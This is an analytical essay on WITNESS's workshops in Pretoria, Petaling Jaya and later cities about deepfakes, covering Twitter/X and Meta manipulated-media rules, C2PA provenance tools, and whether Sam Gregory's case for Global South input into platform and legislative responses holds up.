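Twitter published a draft rule on manipulated media in November 2019 and asked the public to comment. WITNESS put Twitter's survey questions to participants in Pretoria. Most wanted warning labels on misleading photos and videos, and some wanted Twitter to remove them. Those against removal thought it could draw attention to a story that would otherwise fade. According to WITNESS (2020), some journalists and fact-checkers also wanted false videos left up so that they could debunk them, since viewers might remember a fake after it was removed.

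One survey question was whether Twitter should allow misleading media as long as it caused no physical harm. Participants thought this test was too narrow because it ignored mental and emotional harm, which could lead to physical harm later. Their objection applied more to the survey than to Twitter's draft, in which the company already proposed to remove media that could "lead to other serious harm".

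Participants were more doubtful about how Twitter would apply the rule. The company had no regional office in Africa, and they questioned whether it could judge local context or detect misleading posts in indigenous languages. They also expected repressive governments to press it to censor critics, so WITNESS asked for clear protection for satire and a right of appeal as well.

The rule Twitter adopted in February 2020 was close to what most of the Pretoria group wanted. Roth and Achuthan, the Twitter managers who announced it, said the company would label deceptively altered media and could remove it if it was likely to cause harm. Their examples of harm included physical danger, stalking, voter suppression and threats to privacy. But little of the credit belongs to the workshop, because Twitter had received more than 6,500 responses, and nearly nine in ten people found labels acceptable.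 Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) predicted that politicians who wanted more deletions would be dissatisfied.

The platforms group in Petaling Jaya met two days before Twitter began labelling, and could not agree whether platforms should remove deepfakes or label them. It agreed on other requests, including a report button in every messaging app, help for smaller platforms, and a way to stop sexual images spreading from one site to another. One participant objected that any moderation of WhatsApp's encrypted messages would amount to surveillance.

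Participants were also wary of new laws. Some in Pretoria wanted legislation against deepfakes, but others pointed out that African governments had already taxed social media and told bloggers to register. The human rights group in Petaling Jaya complained that legislators used "fake news" laws in ways that harmed human rights and missed the underlying problem.

Twitter, now called X, has kept much of its written rule. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) still promised labels and protected satire, and by then also covered genuine media shown out of context. X later merged this policy into a general one, and stated in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the merger removed no policy language. But the April 2025 version, X's *Authenticity* (2025), no longer lists labels among the possible penalties or specifically exempts satirical media, though it allows parody accounts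 and appeals.

X has since brought back labels. In November 2025 users noticed a "Manipulated media" tag on a faked video about the US Department of Homeland Security's account, according to PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels while eyebrows raise* (2025). Elon Musk, X's owner, promoted the feature in January 2026, after people used his chatbot Grok to undress women and minors in pictures. He gave few details, as PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) noted, so the Pretoria participants' question of who decides what is misleading still had no clear answer. In March X added a penalty for undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict, but Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) noted that it covers only creators who receive a share of X's revenue.

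Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, has similar gaps. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that Meta labels AI video only when users disclose it or someone refers the case to a specialist team. The board considered this too weak for the amount of AI content. In the case under review, it decided that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, but that the post did not meet the threshold for removal, which involves imminent physical harm. Participants in Pretoria would probably have approved of the label but argued about the threshold.

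### Provenance and the people behind the camera

Provenance tools let honest users show where their media came from and how it was made, whereas detectors try to catch forgers. In 2020 Adobe, Twitter and the New York Times were designing a shared standard for these tools through the Content Authenticity Initiative. WITNESS had set out fourteen dilemmas about their risks in a report called "Ticks or It Didn't Happen". It worried most that governments or platforms would make a voluntary tool compulsory. People filming police violence in Brazil might then have to reveal their identities or have their videos dismissed. Viewers might also take a tick as proof that a video was true.

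Gregory presented five design questions to the group in Petaling Jaya, and WITNESS recorded the answers.

| Question | Choices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| How closely should tools track identity? | A well-known author is essential for trust, or is a barrier for people in dangerous work | Nobody backed the first statement and everyone backed the second |
| How much editing should viewers see? | Every edit, a short summary, or a record with some edits hidden | Opinions differed |
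| Must a tool track a file from the moment of capture? | Yes, or accept files with an unknown history | One participant favoured accepting them, with strong extra checks |
| Must people record and edit online? | Yes, or work offline and upload later | Offline |
| Who should see the information? | Everyone, platforms only, or people the user chooses | People the user chooses |

The identity vote is the most striking result. The two statements are compatible, because naming a video's author can make the video more credible and also put the author in danger. One participant noted that journalists like to cite a named source but sometimes have to protect one. The vote is better evidence that everyone recognised the danger than that they saw no value in names.

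A participant who collected videos for trials said courts needed to know about edits, but a short summary would do. A full log could expose sources if it fell into the wrong hands. Another participant, discussing offline work, recalled that citizen journalists in Myanmar had thrown about 3,000 smartphones into rivers, afraid that the authorities would shoot them if they found the phones. Offline recording helps people without a connection, but anything they have not uploaded can be lost with the phone.

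Gregory closed the session with WITNESS's own principles for provenance tools. Creators should be free to choose whether to use them, and the law should never require it. Users should control their privacy, and there should be open tools for independent checks. Designers should start from the needs of the people who stand to gain or lose most. Provenance data should count as one signal of authenticity, never as confirmation that a video is trustworthy.

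The current standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), embeds provenance information in a file as metadata, which platforms can use to identify and label AI-generated content. The limits of metadata support Gregory's last principle. Google warns users in *Learn more about an image* that some of the metadata it displays may be wrong because editing tools can change it. Participants in Pretoria learned that platforms deliberately removed metadata for privacy and legal reasons, and the Tehran clip lost its metadata when someone filmed a screen.

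Companies also apply the standard unevenly. The Oversight Board cited reports that Meta properly labels only some of the output of its own AI tools. An audit described in Indicator's *X and Trump admin decide fact checking is good actually* found that AI content often lacked provenance metadata and that platforms did not consistently detect it. Provenance is still optional in practice, only partly because creators have a choice and often because companies have not applied it.

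Some provenance marking may soon be less optional, because the European Union is drawing up a code of practice under its AI Act on how to disclose AI-generated media. WITNESS has called for stronger standards in the code. This need not conflict with Gregory's opt-in principle, which was meant to protect people who film abuses, because a rule that AI companies must mark what their software generates does not require a witness to identify herself. She is still at risk if viewers come to expect a provenance record on every real video, because hers may not have one.

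## Why did Gregory say the Global South should shape the response, and does the argument hold?

Gregory argued that companies and lawmakers in the United States and Europe were choosing responses to deepfakes that would affect people everywhere, and that they would choose badly without help from people who had already lived through disinformation. His argument is convincing for platforms, whose rules apply worldwide, but weaker for laws, because governments in the Global South write many of their own. Separately, there is little evidence that WITNESS's workshops changed any company's or lawmaker's decision.

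### The case he made in 2019

Gregory explained his reasoning most fully in *A scientist's opinion*, his December 2019 interview with the European Science-Media Hub. He said that people in Silicon Valley, Washington and Brussels were leading the discussion of solutions, yet vulnerable communities in the Global South had "borne the brunt" of similar misinformation. These communities also used different tools, such as WhatsApp instead of Facebook. He argued that solutions should therefore reflect their experience. He thought this was urgent because solutions might otherwise "outrun the problems and threats". People elsewhere would then have to live with American and European answers to questions such as who could use detection tools and how platforms should handle WhatsApp.

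Gregory's case combines an argument about knowledge with one about fairness. People who have dealt with false rumours on WhatsApp know things that an engineer in California doesn't, so consulting them should produce better rules. They also deserve a say in rules that might harm them, even if they would tell the engineer nothing new. Gregory appealed to fairness when WITNESS launched the São Paulo report, warning against decisions that excluded "the voices of people who will most be harmed". If activists in Pretoria and Chicago wanted the same things, only the argument about knowledge would lose much of its force.

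Gregory offered no figures to show that the Global South had suffered most, and the lynchings in India and the attacks on Nigerian businesses in South Africa, though serious, don't establish that either. But his argument holds as long as the Global South has problems that designers in California are likely to overlook. WhatsApp is a good example, because a label designed for public posts is of little use in encrypted chats that the company cannot read. Participants at a later workshop in São Paulo told WITNESS that WhatsApp was Brazil's most popular social media platform, helped by mobile plans that don't charge for the data it uses.

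### Syria and the reach of platform rules

Most users of the big platforms live outside the United States, but WITNESS (2019) argued after the Pretoria workshop that the companies put American users, legislators and investors first. Gregory cited Syria as an example of the possible consequences. He said platforms that used AI to find and remove graphic violence and terrorist content had taken down hundreds of thousands of videos containing evidence of war crimes.

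Software may have difficulty distinguishing an armed group's recruitment video from a survivor's recording of the same bombing, so a company that fears punishment for hosting the recruitment video has a reason to remove both. Gregory expected similar mistakes if American or European law required platforms to act against deepfakes. Companies might enforce the requirement worldwide as "de facto law", including in countries where they had too few moderators to judge videos well or where the government pressed them to delete criticism.

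He gave no source for the number of Syrian videos, and it would be hard to count the evidence in videos that are no longer online. But his colleague Dia Kayyali described the same general problem in Petaling Jaya. According to WITNESS, Kayyali said platforms had removed many human rights videos, including first-person accounts, in puzzling circumstances, and had written their moderation rules without consulting civil society around the world in any structured way.

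Consultation might not have saved the Syrian videos, however. Even if Syrian activists had warned the platforms about what their filters would delete, the platforms might still have preferred wrongful deletions to accusations of hosting terrorists. Gregory also asked for narrow laws, transparency and a right of appeal, which would help Syrians whose videos the platforms deleted, even if nobody had consulted them.

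Participants in São Paulo gave a later example of how much depends on decisions made in California. In 2023 Twitter severely restricted outside researchers' access to its data. The participants said this significantly reduced research on disinformation in Brazil and might compromise the 2024 elections there.

Gregory's view that American solutions may not work elsewhere also has some independent support. Meneses (2021) studied why malicious political deepfakes had not affected the 2020 US election and identified four reasons: more active social networks, new laws, the difficulty of getting access to AI, and better public awareness. He warned against assuming that the same formula would work in other political contexts. Participants in Pretoria had already doubted the first condition, because Twitter lacked employees in Africa.

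### Foreign models and home-grown laws

Gregory also worried that other governments would copy American laws. California had just passed a law on deepfakes in elections, and he feared that a ban on "deceptive" content was too easy to abuse. A government with a similar law could call a critic's edited video deceptive when the critic was only arguing a point of view. He still said the California law "could yet be a model".

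Many participants already had experience of laws that restricted online speech. WITNESS (2019) reported three examples from the Pretoria discussion:

- **Uganda** charged people a fee to use social media, which drove millions of poor users offline.
- **Nigeria's** government proposed fining individuals for spreading false or harmful information, and would itself decide what counted.
- **South Africa** had new hate speech laws that critics considered so badly defined that they could silence marginalised groups.

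In Petaling Jaya, Damar Juniarto listed laws and other measures that governments in seven Southeast Asian countries could use to control online speech. Malaysia would have been the eighth, but it had repealed its Anti-Fake News Act the year before. As an example of what can happen when a government decides what is false, he described how Indonesia's communications ministry accused the lawyer Veronica Koman of spreading misinformation in 2019. The news organisation Tempo showed that the government was wrong, and the ministry apologised, but state media kept attacking her.

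These examples support Gregory's fear of vague laws better than his fear of laws copied from abroad. Juniarto's list included Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy and an Indonesian act from 1946, and neither was a response to American or European worries about deepfakes. Governments that want to punish critics can do so without copying a foreign law. Participants at a 2023 workshop in Nairobi did complain of a tendency to copy European and American legislation without proper consideration, but Jackson and Castellanos give no example in their summary.

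Places other than Silicon Valley, Washington and Brussels also mattered. Johnson records that WITNESS's presenters in Pretoria added Beijing to the list. By May 2024 Brazil was considering several AI bills, and its electoral court had ordered political parties to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. Several participants in São Paulo thought Brazil was moving too fast. They considered the legal requirements too abstract and feared that early rules would delay better-informed ones. Gregory had the same worry about solutions getting ahead of problems, but the participants' concern was about Brazilian lawmakers.

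### Do priorities differ by region?

After Pretoria, WITNESS wrote that perceived threats "vary greatly from place to place". After Petaling Jaya, it reported "significant consistency" across its Global South workshops in both the threats and the solutions that participants chose. These claims seem to conflict, but both could be true if the main difference is between the Global South and the United States. The workshops suggest that it is, since participants were more worried about their own governments and about violence than people in the American debate were.

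But WITNESS acknowledged that people in Pretoria and the United States had the same fear of sexual deepfakes of female activists and of rumours meant to discredit critics. It also wrote that the São Paulo group's concern about attacks on journalists and activists "echoes global concerns".

The best test would have been to have American activists vote on the same threats under the same rules. WITNESS had a chance to do this in 2020, when it held a US workshop with MediaJustice, an organisation with links to grassroots organisers across the country. WITNESS (2020) called the workshop an extension of the earlier series but published no ranking of threats in its account. Participants discussed the "emotional core" that makes a conspiracy theory attractive, and practised tracing images and videos, which many had never done before. Their interest in basic skills resembles the Pretoria group's preference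 for media literacy. The American meeting of June 2018 is also a poor comparison, because the participants were mainly technologists, researchers and journalists.

The more important difference may therefore be between people who face the police at protests and people who write policy, wherever they live. Gregory's wording is compatible with this, since he wanted to focus on "marginalised people and, more broadly, people outside the US and Western Europe". These groups overlap, but a protester in Chicago may belong only to the first and a government minister in Singapore only to the second.

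The term "Global South" also hides differences between countries. WITNESS chose Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia partly because they had strong media and an established civil society. That made a useful discussion more likely, but people in countries with neither may need different help. Circumstances varied widely even within the Petaling Jaya workshop. About 40 Indonesian news organisations were already sharing fact-checking work, and Taiwanese groups were asking older people to pass on suspicious stories to a national fact-checking centre. A Cambodian trainer needed pictures simple enough for villagers who spoke several languages. An Indian participant expected that increased moderation would cause a political backlash, because right-wing groups already accused Facebook's fact-checkers of left-wing bias.

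WITNESS's *Backgrounder Deepfakes in 2021* (2021) later combined the main concerns from Brazil, Africa and Southeast Asia into a single list. This is convenient for policymakers, but it leaves out the local detail that was Gregory's reason for consulting people in each region.

### Who speaks for the communities?

Most participants were professionals or experienced activists, and they didn't always share the point of view of the people they wanted to help. The media literacy group in Petaling Jaya chose to educate young people and housewives because a study had found that they were "the main culprits" in sharing false messages, but housewives might have described the problem differently.

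WITNESS made some effort to hear from communities directly by inviting people from the favelas to its meetings in Rio and São Paulo. Lana Souza's account of favela residents who worried about getting home alive is more specific than most of what the professionals said. But no community chose her or any other participant to represent it.

WITNESS's own position is awkward as well. Johnson says the Pretoria workshop was meant to "explicitly counter US dominance", but WITNESS (2021) gives its address as Brooklyn, New York. At the time of the workshop, it had about 15 staff in the United States and 20 elsewhere. WITNESS chose the subject, put the list of threats on the wall and decided what to tell companies afterwards.

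The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), because people can speak but have no power to make officials act on what they say. WITNESS could not have given participants that power, since it controls neither the platforms nor any legislature. It could only give them information and contacts, and pass on what they said.

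Participants in Nairobi similarly told WITNESS that, despite targeted efforts, they had not been able to influence legislation or policy. They wanted African organisations to lead regional networks that could get "into the room" themselves, partly by supplying research that lawmakers lacked. They also objected that AI companies relied on exploitative relationships with the people affected by their products, which consultation would not end.

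WITNESS published these criticisms, and its recommendations from the same year partly address them. In *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023), WITNESS asks companies and legislators to base their threat models on the experience of vulnerable and excluded people. It also asks for detection tools designed around the needs of civil society and the media, but companies and legislators would still decide whether to act on either request.

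### Did the priorities last?

WITNESS's later workshops give some indication of whether the fears of 2019 and 2020 were temporary. A West African meeting in 2021 followed up the Pretoria workshop's call for a better regional understanding of disinformation. In March 2023, over 20 people from Uganda, Kenya, Ghana, South Africa, Nigeria and Zambia met in Nairobi, according to WITNESS (2023). All of these countries except Zambia had also been represented in Pretoria.

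Jackson and Castellanos found that many of the threats discussed in Nairobi resembled the earlier ones, including the liar's dividend, attacks on activists' credibility, violence against women and incitement to ethnic conflict. Participants had now tried image generators, and they were more worried about the volume of fakes, elections and, after Covid-19, public health. One participant described a doctored recording in which a Nigerian presidential candidate and his allies seemed to plot to rig the vote. In another example, from Ghana, a politician called a recording of himself fake and journalists had no way to check.

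Participants in Nairobi still considered shallowfakes a bigger problem than deepfakes, although one speaker said deepfakes had become a major challenge in Africa. In São Paulo the following year, gender-based violence was again the theme that resonated most.

Participants at a workshop in Bangkok on 31 July and 1 August 2024 raised similar concerns. In *Fortifying the Truth in the Age of Synthetic Media and Generative AI*, Boonpattanaporn records fears about false political narratives, loss of trust, attacks on vulnerable groups and fabricated evidence in court. Participants also discussed a "detection equity gap", where the people who most need detection tools have the least access to them.

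A participant in Bangkok said that during a Baloch national gathering, state agencies had shut down the internet and then shown AI-doctored videos to deny that any protests were happening. The human rights group in Petaling Jaya had worried about almost exactly this in 2020. If the account is accurate, it is an example of the state use that participants had feared and that was so hard to document. But Boonpattanaporn's summary does not identify the videos, so the claim rests on one participant's testimony.

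WITNESS is partly responsible for the continuity between workshops. It opened the Nairobi workshop by explaining how it prioritised threats, and Jacobo Castellanos, who co-wrote the Nairobi report, also edited the Bangkok report. Still, participants in these later workshops had used the technology and seen real cases, so they had more experience to draw on than the people who voted in 2019.

### What reached companies and lawmakers

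WITNESS had several ways to pass on what it heard. It sent the Pretoria group's comments to Twitter. Facebook was represented at the Petaling Jaya workshop and gave a presentation at the West African meeting. This shows that WITNESS had access to the companies, but not that they changed anything as a result.

Gregory's work on provenance brought him closest to an actual decision. According to his Tech Policy Press biography, he co-chaired the Threats and Harms Taskforce of C2PA, the organisation that was writing the standard. The workshops' contribution is less clear. WITNESS had published its warnings about provenance tools in December 2019, three months before everyone at the Petaling Jaya workshop agreed that a known identity could be a barrier for people in dangerous work, so the vote may have strengthened Gregory's case, but he already held the position.

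Gregory took the argument to Congress twice in 2023. WITNESS (2023) reports that he spoke about transparency in AI to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September. His written testimony for a House hearing on 8 November, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (Gregory, 2023), cited all three workshops in a footnote. He told members that people affected by existing harms should be "central to the discussion and prioritization of solutions". He also repeated the workshops' warning against teaching people to look for visual mistakes.

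Participants in Pretoria and Petaling Jaya were afraid of their own governments. Gregory told the House that consultations had raised concern about "foreign governments" using the technology against journalists and human rights defenders. This was accurate from an American point of view, since the governments of Uganda and Myanmar are foreign to Congress, but it made a fear of repression at home sound more like the American fear of foreign interference.

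The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up Action Needed to Combat Proliferation of Harmful Deepfakes* (2023) quoted Gregory on the rapid growth of sexual deepfakes. Participants had raised that harm at all three workshops, but his estimate came from a separate analysis of videos on public websites. The committee noticed what he said about women, but the quotation isn't evidence that the workshops influenced a bill.
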